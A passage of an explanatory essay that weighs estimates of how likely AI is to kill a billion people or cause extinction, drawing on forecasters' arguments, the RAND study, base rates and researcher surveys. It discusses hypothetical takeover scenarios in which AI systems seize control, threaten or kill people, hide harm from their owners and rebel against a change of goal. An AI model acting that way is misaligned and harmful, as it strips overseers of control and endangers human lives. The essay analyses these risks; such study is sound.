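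Another commenter objected that an AI could care slightly about people and still devote no resources to them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the basket with apples. Similarly, an AI that valued people a little and distant galaxies a lot might choose the galaxies every time, since even a billionth of everything it could reach might include whole galaxies. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however much could be done with that share. He argued that people often behave like this, and that few would kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. The commenter thought this was a quirk of human minds that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Examples of human behaviour can't settle whether a superintelligence would share it.

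### Deaths in the struggle for power

A very slight concern for people would not protect them if killing them helped an AI to win. Greenblatt thought AIs would be more likely to kill for this reason if they were less powerful, because they would have more to fear from human resistance. Christiano thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was war between AI systems. A few days' delay would hardly matter to an AI that ruled alone, but it could decide a war, and the AIs fighting it might seize whatever people needed to live. Weaker systems might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

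Greenblatt kept his estimate for this cause fairly low, partly because human coups tend to kill only a small fraction of a country's people. His critics answered that a coup leader wants subjects to rule and has to worry about foreign sanctions, whereas an AI with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trading partners. He replied that an AI gradually gaining influence would often do better to wait, since mass killing would provoke a stronger response from survivors. He conceded that with many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one would be more likely to find mass killing useful.

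### Christiano's one in two

Christiano's 2023 estimates imply a similar figure. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die through one, so if AI took over, there would be about a 50% chance that most humans would die. He gave the same answer directly in his reply to Soares, writing that billions of deaths were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". "Most humans" means more than four billion, so his chance of at least one billion deaths must be at least as high.

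The 22% and the 11% aren't perfectly comparable, because the 11% has a ten-year limit. The 22% is made up of 15 points for takeovers by AI that people build and seven for later takeovers by AI that other AI has built. If most of the later takeovers happened after the ten years, the 11% should be divided by 15% rather than 22%, and the chance of mass death if AI took control would be nearer 73%.

He gives a separate 9% chance of mass death without a takeover, compared with 11% from a takeover, so on his numbers preventing every takeover would still leave nearly half the risk of mass death. His takeover figures also assume that people will try to prevent one. In a later comment, he put the chance of takeover by AI that people build at about 50%, instead of 15%, if nobody tried.

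Christiano described all these numbers as best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate related to his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that. The numbers are also more than three years old.

His agreement with Greenblatt is also not independent confirmation, because both men took part in the 2023 discussion with Soares and share many of the same arguments. Greenblatt has changed his estimates too. In that discussion he first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. He later lowered this to 20%, and gave about a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. After publishing his 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again and put the chance that industrial growth alone would kill more than half of humanity at about 35%.

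### Could AI kill everyone?

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

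RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't rule out extinction through disease, but they couldn't say whether it was likely. Deliberate heating came closest to being a clear extinction threat because it could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the team found it unclear how AI would contribute to this, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

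An AI could cause extinction by any of these means only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after the people who maintained it were dead. Vermeer concluded that causing extinction would be "immensely challenging" and could not happen by accident, but he thought it plausible that somebody would create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

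In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory asked why a system far more intelligent than the RAND team would limit itself to the three methods the team had thought of. A reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a critic who believes in a fourth method ought to name one. That seems fair, although failing to name one wouldn't prove that none exists.

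The Observatory also objected that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had won control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. This is a good reason not to assume that the difficulty of killing everyone would prevent a takeover. But the example also counts against assuming that a takeover must be bloody, because the same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people.

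RAND's four requirements matter most while people still run the world. An AI that already controlled the power stations, factories and armies would have little need to hide or to persuade anyone, and would probably have found a way to manage without human maintenance. The study is therefore mainly relevant to whether AI could exterminate people who were still in charge, and much less to Greenblatt's question, which assumes AI has already taken control. Vermeer's point that extinction could not happen by accident applies to the three scenarios his team studied, none of which was the unchecked industrial growth that worries Greenblatt and Soares.

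The RAND study has even less bearing on whether an AI would kill a billion people. The last survivors are the hardest to kill, because they live in remote places or isolate themselves once they see what is happening, so the AI RAND imagines has to keep acting after society has collapsed. An AI could kill a billion people, or seven billion, without reaching any of these survivors. A disease that left 800,000 survivors, as in Vermeer's example, would not by itself cause extinction, but it would kill more than eight billion people. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, or fewer than about two billion people, so it too could kill a billion without causing extinction.

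Forecasters who doubt that AI will cause extinction often point to the physical difficulty of killing everyone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports their argument that an AI might not bother to hunt down remote communities, since they would pose no threat to it. The article argues that those communities would still have to live with the side effects of whatever the AI did next. Whether they survived would then depend on how quickly the AI expanded its industry and whether it cared about them.

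### Is a toll of about a billion likely?

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin argued that a superintelligence would probably kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. He gave a 63% chance that it would kill less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it would cause human extinction or leave only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of something in between. These figures include the possibility that AI never takes over. If AI did take over, he expected about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

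Levin thought people would fight an AI that was wrecking the planet, and would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He therefore found it hard to imagine an AI that cared enough to spare some people but not enough to avoid killing billions of others. He also pointed out that hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until something overwhelms them, after which deaths can rise suddenly. Air crashes seemed to him to follow a similar pattern. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill roughly a third or a half of the passengers.

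Levin also questioned Greenblatt's description of a careful AI that considers how little it would lose by keeping people alive. He wrote that when current systems defy their users, they are usually behaving erratically or playing a malicious character. A future system with similar faults might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

The comparison with air crashes is fairly weak, because everyone on an aeroplane goes through the same impact, whereas people are spread across continents and some live on remote islands. That is why RAND found extinction so hard to bring about. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, but it applies best to an AI powerful enough to overcome that resistance. A less capable AI might kill a great many people before being defeated.

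One researcher suggested three ways AI could kill about a billion people without coming close to causing extinction: a war with weapons of mass destruction, the slaughter of part of the population to secure the AI's hold on the rest, and severe environmental damage. The researcher guessed that the death tolls from such events would be spread widely around one billion. The Second World War killed a share of the world's population equal to about 300 million people today, so a billion deaths would be roughly three times worse in proportion. Killing that many people wouldn't require an AI to have unlimited power or to be just kind enough to spare the rest.

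Several of these disasters could happen without AI taking control. A war might end with people still in control, and a rogue AI might kill hundreds of millions before somebody shut it down. Greenblatt's figures include deaths from failed attempts that came before a successful takeover, but they leave out worlds in which every attempt fails. Such failures may matter most for human-level AI, which would be more likely than a superintelligence to start a fight it couldn't win.

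If Levin is right that few disasters would kill a billion people without killing nearly everyone, the probabilities of extinction and of at least a billion deaths must be close. He puts the chance of extinction or near-extinction at 29% and the chance of at least a billion deaths at no more than 37%. Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and at least a 43% chance of killing a billion people. The sceptic who considers a billion deaths 500 times as likely as extinction must believe that only one in 500 of these catastrophes would kill everyone.

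## Historical base rates and the case for one in a thousand

That sceptic is titotal, a computational physicist who posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. When another user asked for rough percentages, titotal put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at one in a thousand and the chance of it causing extinction at one in 500,000. In titotal's view, AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe in several ways, but extinction in almost none. The user had offered to limit the question to the next century, but titotal gave no deadline. Titotal added that the numbers deserved little weight because forecasting isn't useful for open-ended, long-term questions.

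The one in a thousand figure includes people using obedient AI to kill, because the user asked about AI in general. Elsewhere, titotal calls malevolent people a much greater threat than AI that turns on humanity by itself, so badly specified AI presumably accounts for the smaller part of the figure.

### Why titotal expects a takeover to fail

These numbers don't come from a calculation, but titotal has written a series of essays on the subject and summarized them in *The bullseye framework*. It argues that an AI must both want to conquer the world and be able to. Developers reject systems that behave badly, so goals should become safe enough fairly early. Defeating all of humanity is so hard that the ability to do it should come late, if at all. Most of the dangerous systems would therefore be ones that rebel and fail.

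Many arguments for AI catastrophe assume a system that pursues one fixed goal above everything else. titotal argues that training is unlikely to produce one, using the example of an AI that runs a red-paint factory and learns by trial and error. If the AI discovers that injuring a security guard produces more red liquid, its owners shut it down and delete it. It might get away with a little hidden harm, but beyond that each additional death makes deletion more likely, and killing helps it again only if it defeats everyone. Trial and error tends to settle on behaviour that is rewarded at each step, so it should steer systems away from mass killing. A fanatical system would also be fragile. If the company decided to switch to blue paint, an AI devoted to red would have to rebel at once, whether or not it was ready, while a more flexible one would accept the change.

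According to one common argument, advanced AI will act as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of value, because otherwise others could lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss, which a competent system would not allow. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that this argument fails, though he thinks its failure points to more plausible ones. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* adds that nobody observes single-minded agents in practice. But an AI could be dangerous without being single-minded. Carlsmith's argument requires only that it plans well and has some goal that power would help it achieve. Deleting the systems that are caught misbehaving could also favour the ones that hide what they are doing.

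Competition is another reason for titotal's optimism. AIs with incompatible goals would threaten one another as well as people, and a system that expected a stronger rival soon would have to attack early or give up. *The polarity problem* compares two scenarios. In one, a single superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. In the other, there are many superintelligences and 10% of them are aligned, so humanity would at least have some powerful defenders. This argument holds only if alignment succeeds or fails separately in each system, which Carlsmith doubted. Competition may also do more to prevent a takeover than to prevent deaths, since Christiano thought war between AI systems was the most likely way for people to die after a takeover.

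The most original part of the case is the argument that an overconfident AI may attack too early and fail. titotal's *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) is named after a video-game player who ruins his team's plan by charging in too soon. It describes a thousand AIs secretly preparing to attack humanity. Each needs ten years to prepare but has to estimate that figure for itself. The estimates average ten years, and about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after just under four years. With ten systems, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years. With three, it has a reasonable chance of coming on time and about the same chance of coming at least four years early. A failed attack would frighten people into acting, much as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, changed airport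 security for decades.

The simulation draws each AI's estimate independently, but a thousand copies of the same model would probably share the same mistake, so the results for three systems may be the better guide. As titotal concedes, the argument also fails if an AI goes from harmless to unbeatable very quickly. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky reply that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI. But titotal already expects weaker AIs to attack first. The two sides disagree about whether people who had seen a weak AI kill would stop building stronger ones.

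Finally, titotal argues that an AI, however intelligent, could not design a secret weapon by calculation alone. Many problems in physics and chemistry are too large to solve exactly, and approximate answers have to be checked by experiment. For example, no known method guarantees an answer within 1% for every material's band gap, a property that helps determine how well the material conducts electricity. A plan that depends on new microscopic machines would need many trials, which take time and might expose the AI. Grilo, who collected and ranked the essays in *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (2024), finds this persuasive but notes that an AI could discover efficient shortcuts, as the program AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins. The argument also matters less for weapons that already exist, such as nuclear bombs and known diseases.

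These reasons can support an estimate of one in a thousand without any of them being overwhelming. Once badly specified human-level AI exists, it is enough to have a 10% chance that it attempts something that could kill on a vast scale, a 10% chance that such an attempt gets past rival systems and forewarned governments, and a 10% chance that it then kills a billion people. The steps are linked, though, because a system that makes such an attempt may well have good reason to expect success.

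These reasons also support a low chance of extinction much better than a low chance of a billion deaths. In reply to a critic, titotal described a rogue AI that kills ten million people before anyone stops it, after which regulation and research make the next attack harder. Humanity survives in this example, but ten million deaths is already 1% of a billion. One reader of *The bullseye framework* objected more broadly that titotal had argued against many particular disasters without describing how humanity survives in the long term. *The bullseye framework* does sketch two such futures, one in which specialised systems never develop a will to rebel and another in which repeated failed rebellions lead to strict control or a ban. Both rely on people having plenty of time, and titotal expected human-level AI to be decades away.

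### Garfinkel's range and Grilo's much lower figures

Ben Garfinkel, who gave an estimate of 0.4% in his review of Carlsmith's report, has separately put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. Someone suggested to him that people who accept the classic arguments about AI should say about 10%, and that those who reject them but expect AI to become very powerful should say about 1%. Garfinkel roughly agreed, though he thought the classic arguments, if right, might support a substantially higher figure. Sceptical forecasters in a structured debate gave a median of 0.12%, near the bottom of Garfinkel's range.

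Garfinkel's range, like Carlsmith's estimate, is for existential catastrophe rather than deaths. He is also more optimistic than most about other man-made dangers, partly because history suggests that civilisation recovers. Complex societies arose independently several times, and people eventually reversed great collapses such as the fall of the Roman Empire. This history of recovery is a reason to expect fewer permanent disasters, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer deaths.

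Vasco Grilo, another writer on the forum, gives much lower figures. He puts the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next ten years at about one in a million, although in one comment he gave that as the chance per year. He once calculated a 0.004% chance, or one in 25,000, that an AI malfunction would cause human extinction before 2100. He took predictions about smaller AI catastrophes from the forecasting website Metaculus and extended them with a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in a disaster's size reduces its probability by the same proportion. On curves fitted to past wars, for example, a war ten times as deadly is about 2.5% as likely.

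Grilo also illustrated how warnings might reduce the risk. Suppose AI causes one death a year, and each doubling of the death toll is half as likely because society reacts to smaller disasters. The annual chance of a given death toll is then one divided by the number of deaths. Extinction, at eight billion deaths, would have a one-in-eight-billion chance per year. A billion deaths would have a one-in-a-billion chance per year, or one in ten million per century.

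The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling halves the probability. If each doubling instead left the probability at 68% of its previous value, the chance of a billion deaths would rise to about one in a thousand per century, ten thousand times as high. Nobody has measured how strongly society would react to an AI disaster, so we can't tell from Grilo's illustration which of these numbers is closer to the truth.

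A power law may also be the wrong model for AI disasters. Another forum user gave estimates that implied a 6% chance of extinction from AI within ten years. Grilo pointed out that if AI disasters followed the pattern of wars, a 6% chance of extinction would imply a 239% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, which is impossible. The user answered that a superintelligent AI would kill everybody or nobody, so its death tolls would not follow such a curve. Levin's argument in the previous section was similar. A power law may describe failed attacks by weak systems fairly well, but an AI that had defeated every human defence would have nothing to slow it down as the toll rose.

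Grilo's work on war shows how much such results depend on the choice of curve. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits many types of curve to the share of the world's population killed in conflict each year from 1400 to 2000. About one type in twenty gives an annual chance of extinction of 5% or more, which Grilo considered far too high. He gave more weight to curves fitted only to the deadliest years, because deadlier years quickly become rarer once conflict kills more than about 0.1% of humanity. A curve fitted to the 33 deadliest years gives an annual chance of about one in six billion. His preferred estimate in *Can a war cause human extinction?* was about one in 16 trillion.

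A reader of *Can a war cause human extinction?* replied that a number this small suggests "something must be going wrong". Others objected that the same method would badly underestimate the danger from asteroids, because small impacts are weak evidence about the rare ones large enough to kill everyone. Grilo answered that his data come closer to the event in question, since the worst year of war killed 0.3% of humanity. A billion deaths would still be about 40 times that share. He agreed that an astronomically low estimate would make no sense for AI, which he treats as a separate risk.

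Grilo's earlier *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (2022) took a different approach, combining Metaculus forecasts with personal guesses, some of them from the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. It found AI about as important relative to other dangers as the philosopher Toby Ord does, who puts the existential risk from misaligned AI at about 10% over a century. So the low figures come from treating extinction of any kind as extremely unlikely, not from ranking AI low among the threats to humanity.

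### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

No invention has ever caused a catastrophe that killed a billion people, and humans have never gone extinct. The observed base rate is therefore zero, but such a short record doesn't prove that these events are impossible, just as ten safe road crossings don't prove that the eleventh carries no risk.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening in each trial, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before any trials take place. If the event has then happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

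(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if an event has not happened in n trials, the estimated probability that it happens in the next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The estimate is one in 12 after ten safe trials and one in a thousand after 998. Each safe trial lowers the estimate, but it never reaches zero.

It is hard to decide what counts as a trial. One option is to count years. The world has had more than a billion people for about 220 years, and no catastrophe in that time has killed a billion. Another option is to count inventions. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff went through a list of historical inventions and picked out those that someone at the time might reasonably have feared would cause an extinction-scale catastrophe. His results imply about 90 such inventions, or ten if similar ones count together. A third option is to count new species, since human-level AI would be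 a new kind of intelligent agent, and ask how often the arrival of one caused many others to die out.

Laplace's rule gives these answers:

| What counts as a trial | Trials | Times the event happened | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | 300,000 | 0 | Human extinction | 0.03% in the next century |
| Years with over a billion people | 220 | 0 | A billion deaths | 31% in the next century |
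| Individual threatening inventions | 90 | 0 | Either | 1.1% for the next invention |
| Kinds of threatening invention | 10 | 0 | Either | 8.3% for the next kind |
| Primate species | 450 | 1 | Many other species die out | 0.4% for the next species |
| Great ape species | 8 | 1 | Many other species die out | 20% for the next species |
| Species with human-level intelligence | 1 | 1 | Many other species die out | 67% for the next species |

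The estimates run from 0.03% to 67%, although every row uses the same formula and reasonably accurate history. The 31% estimate is high mainly because 220 years is a short record for judging a risk over the next hundred years, and the formula ignores everything else we know about how disasters happen. The 67% estimate is based on a single case. A forecaster would need 998 safe inventions to get an estimate of one in a thousand, and could find that many only by including many that nobody had reason to fear.

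The rule gives the same probability for a billion deaths as for extinction, because no invention has caused either. The factor of 500 between titotal's two estimates must therefore come from something other than this record, such as knowledge of how hard it is to kill people in remote places.

The result also depends on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight than Laplace's to frequencies close to 0 or 1. For an event that has never happened, his formula is 1 ÷ (2n + 2), which gives about 4.5% for ten kinds of invention and 0.5% for 90 individual ones, roughly half of Laplace's answers. He thought these figures should probably be treated as upper limits, because they leave out facts such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He also calculated that if each of the ten kinds of invention had carried a 37% risk of extinction,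 humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. The record is therefore strong evidence against risks above 37%, but it can't show whether the risk is 1% or one in a thousand.

### A collection of reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gathered dozens of historical comparisons for superhuman AI and sorted them into six groups. He used five of them to estimate the chance of extinction within 50 years of such an AI's arrival, and the sixth, governments and corporations, only to estimate what share of the world's resources AI might control.

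| Comparison | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Species that met a more capable one | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Harm from AI so far, extrapolated | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| All five combined | 3.75% | 0.03% |

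Freitas-Groff weighted the comparisons by how informative he found them. Species got the most weight, followed by other extinction threats, and the remaining groups got far less. He then calculated an ordinary average and a geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so for that calculation he replaced zeros with the next lowest value. This is why the geometric mean for harm from AI so far is higher than the ordinary average, which would be impossible if both used the same numbers.

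He put little trust in that row. Only a handful of incidents have involved AI killing people, and none of the curves he used to extrapolate from them to eight billion deaths passed a statistical test of fit. The product figures come from records such as recalls of cars, drugs and meat, which are a poor guide to a fault that could kill everyone.

His two combined averages differ by a factor of more than a hundred. As with Bates's simulation, the ordinary average is the better one to bet with if each weight is the probability that its comparison is the right one. But the weights are personal judgements, and most of the 3.75% probably comes from the species comparison, which has both the largest weight and the highest average. A forecaster who thinks animals are a poor guide to AI could reasonably arrive at a far lower estimate.

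Freitas-Groff concluded that different ways of interpreting and combining the comparisons put the probability of extinction between one in 10,000 and one in six, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. One in a thousand is within that range, but titotal's figure for extinction, one in 500,000, is well below it. Only the group of other extinction threats comes close to titotal's figure, with a geometric mean of about one in 270,000. Freitas-Groff thought this group probably understates the danger from AI, which, unlike an asteroid, could look for survivors.

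His estimates of the share of today's human resources that AI would end up controlling ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16–26%. The gap between these figures and his extinction figures surprised him. Past inventions have often transformed the world without killing everyone, and states and companies control much of what individuals would otherwise own. AI could control resources and still leave people better off, so these percentages are not probabilities of a harmful takeover. He did not estimate the chance of a billion deaths.

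### What happened when humans arrived

About half of megafauna species (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them, between roughly 50,000 and 9,000 years ago. Freitas-Groff notes that the losses were much heavier where humans arrived suddenly. The Americas and Australia lost 62–80% of their megafauna, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside humans or their relatives for much longer. Humans wiped out mammoths without hating them, which is why this history worries people who expect AI to be indifferent to humanity. The difference between regions also suggests that an AI that appeared suddenly could be more dangerous than one that developed gradually.

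Freitas-Groff divided the 50% by the number of species in a group that includes humans. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and as far as he knows none of the others has caused an extinction. Dividing by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing by about 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. This treats AI as one more moderately clever species, although people who fear AI do so because it might surpass humans. Freitas-Groff acknowledged this problem, writing that humans may be an unrepresentative case but are also the most intelligent one, so the danger from a superintelligent AI could be even greater than the danger humans posed to animals.

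The estimate also depends on how quickly AI changes the world. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. To get a figure for AI's first 50 years, he gave half the weight to an AI that changes the world as slowly as a biological species and half to one that gets through the equivalent of human history much faster. The slow half contributes almost nothing, so a forecaster who expects AI to act quickly should roughly double the estimate for this group.

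The comparison has other weaknesses. Large animals breed slowly and need a lot of land, and many were good to eat. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across every continent. In those ways they are more like rats, which have done well in a world run by people. Animals also didn't design humans, and couldn't inspect their brains or switch them off. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, so greater intelligence does not always bring power. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful parties often settle into arrangements other than conquest or eradication. But these arrangements arise when both sides are powerful, so the argument is less reassuring if people fall far behind AI.

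The number of species lost is probably the wrong measure for estimating the chance of a billion deaths. A species can survive while most of its members die, and a billion deaths would be about 12% of the human population. Monitored populations of wild animals have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970. This is an average of percentage changes in separate populations, so it doesn't mean that 69% of all wild animals have disappeared. Still, it suggests that a more capable species can kill a great many animals without driving most species to extinction. Someone who takes the comparison with animals seriously should therefore consider mass death considerably more likely than extinction.

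### How much our survival proves

Any historical record that people can study will show that humanity has survived, because otherwise nobody would be there to study it. If a thousand planets like ours each invented ten dangerous technologies, and each technology carried a 5% risk of extinction, about 600 planets would survive. If each technology carried a 37% risk, about ten would. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets would find that no technology had ever caused their extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether those historians could treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

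This objection is much weaker for a billion deaths. If a catastrophe had killed a billion people in the 20th century, billions of others would have been alive to record it, so the absence of one is evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Freitas-Groff also argues that the objection has little force for recent dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which have not existed long enough to remove many possible observers. But their short history also limits what we can infer from them. The inventions that most resemble AI in destructive power have the shortest track records, about 80 years for nuclear weapons and about 50 for modern genetic engineering.

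AI may also be too different from anything in the past for historical base rates to apply. Unlike a bomb, an AI could choose its target and resist being dismantled, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no suitable reference class. Critics of historical comparisons call the debate "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the example that supports the number it already believed. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many possible comparisons, but he thinks the exercise still shows which one an estimate depends on. Of the comparisons he collected, only the disappearance of the megafauna gives a chance of extinction of 50% or more.

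## Surveys of AI researchers and public statements

With no agreed historical comparison to rely on, many people look instead to the opinions of those who study or build AI. Surveys of these people rarely ask about a billion deaths. An exception was an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, collected the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the medians for two of the dangers, the second being weapons built with molecule-sized machinery:

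| Cause of death | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |

For nanotech weapons, the median for extinction is half the median for a billion deaths. For AI, the two medians are equal, which suggests that the typical participant expected a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone else too. Levin reached a similar view many years later, but titotal considers a billion deaths 500 times as likely as extinction.

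People who attend a conference about catastrophes probably worry about them more than most people do, and in 2008 nobody had seen a general-purpose AI system at work. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished three outcomes that later surveys combined.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked people to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

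| Group | Replies | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |

The average over all replies was 18%, but this depends heavily on who was surveyed. The two more pessimistic groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and people in those groups were much more likely to reply. If each group counted equally, the average would be 14%. Müller and Bostrom describe the split as one between theoretical and technical people. But they also say that most people at the conferences on general intelligence do technical work, so a prior interest in human-level AI may explain the pessimism better.

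In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Some of them gave an opinion on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

### Three wordings, two medians

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-known modern survey. In October 2023 its organisers invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 replied, or roughly one in seven. The organisers suspected that wording would affect the answers, so they randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question.

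| What might happen | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such an outcome, so the event in the last row can't be more likely than the one in the first. Yet the researchers who read the narrower description gave higher answers. The groups were large and randomly divided, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of the answers change. The third wording comes closest to describing misaligned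 AI, so its figure is the most relevant in the survey, but the wording also seems to have raised that figure.

The 100-year deadline made little difference. Perhaps most respondents think any danger would come within a century anyway, or perhaps they paid little attention to the deadline.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible put it 17 years away. When others were asked for the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Researchers whose forecasts about their own field depend this much on wording are unlikely to have settled views on extinction.

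None of the three versions mentions a billion deaths, and an answer to any of them may include takeovers that kill nobody. To turn these answers into a probability of mass death, a forecaster needs an estimate, like Greenblatt's, of how likely a takeover is to kill that many people. If someone's 5% covers only AI takeovers, and at least 43% of takeovers kill a billion people, the chance of a billion deaths by this route is at least about 2%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer to the right question because its expert panel considered the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

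Many optimistic respondents also saw some risk of disaster. Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of this group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Who replied, and to what

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 researchers invited, but declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and so promote the idea that AI poses such a threat.

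If many sceptics didn't reply, the survey overstates how worried researchers are. Its organisers found that most groups responded at similar rates, but people of the same age, country and career could still have differed in their opinions according to whether they replied. In the extreme case, everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk at exactly zero. The median for all 20,000 researchers would then be zero, but the mean would still be about 2%, because one in seven replied and their mean estimate was 16%. Correcting for non-response could therefore lower the mean a great deal, but not to one in a thousand.

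*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", an open question that does not suggest any particular danger. It concludes that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them.

The UCL result does not contradict a median of 5%. People can believe in a one-in-twenty chance of extinction at some unknown date and still worry more about something they see every day. More than half of the 2023 respondents thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, among other things, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But the UCL result does count against the idea that most researchers constantly expect a catastrophe. Many of those who wrote "5%" may have done so because they couldn't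 exclude extinction, without having worked out how likely it was.

Researchers also disagree about how fast the work should go. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% were in favour. Those who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed, and they saw more benefits than risks. So someone can be confident that human-level AI will arrive and also expect it to be safe, which in terms of the chain means a high first factor and low later ones.

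In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The apparent shift since 2025 may reflect differences between the surveys, since opposing maximum speed is not the same as favouring a slowdown, and different people answered. Support for a slowdown also doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster. A researcher who puts the chance of a billion deaths at one in a thousand could favour a slowdown because the expected toll is still a million deaths, or because of concerns about jobs.

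### How firmly people hold their numbers

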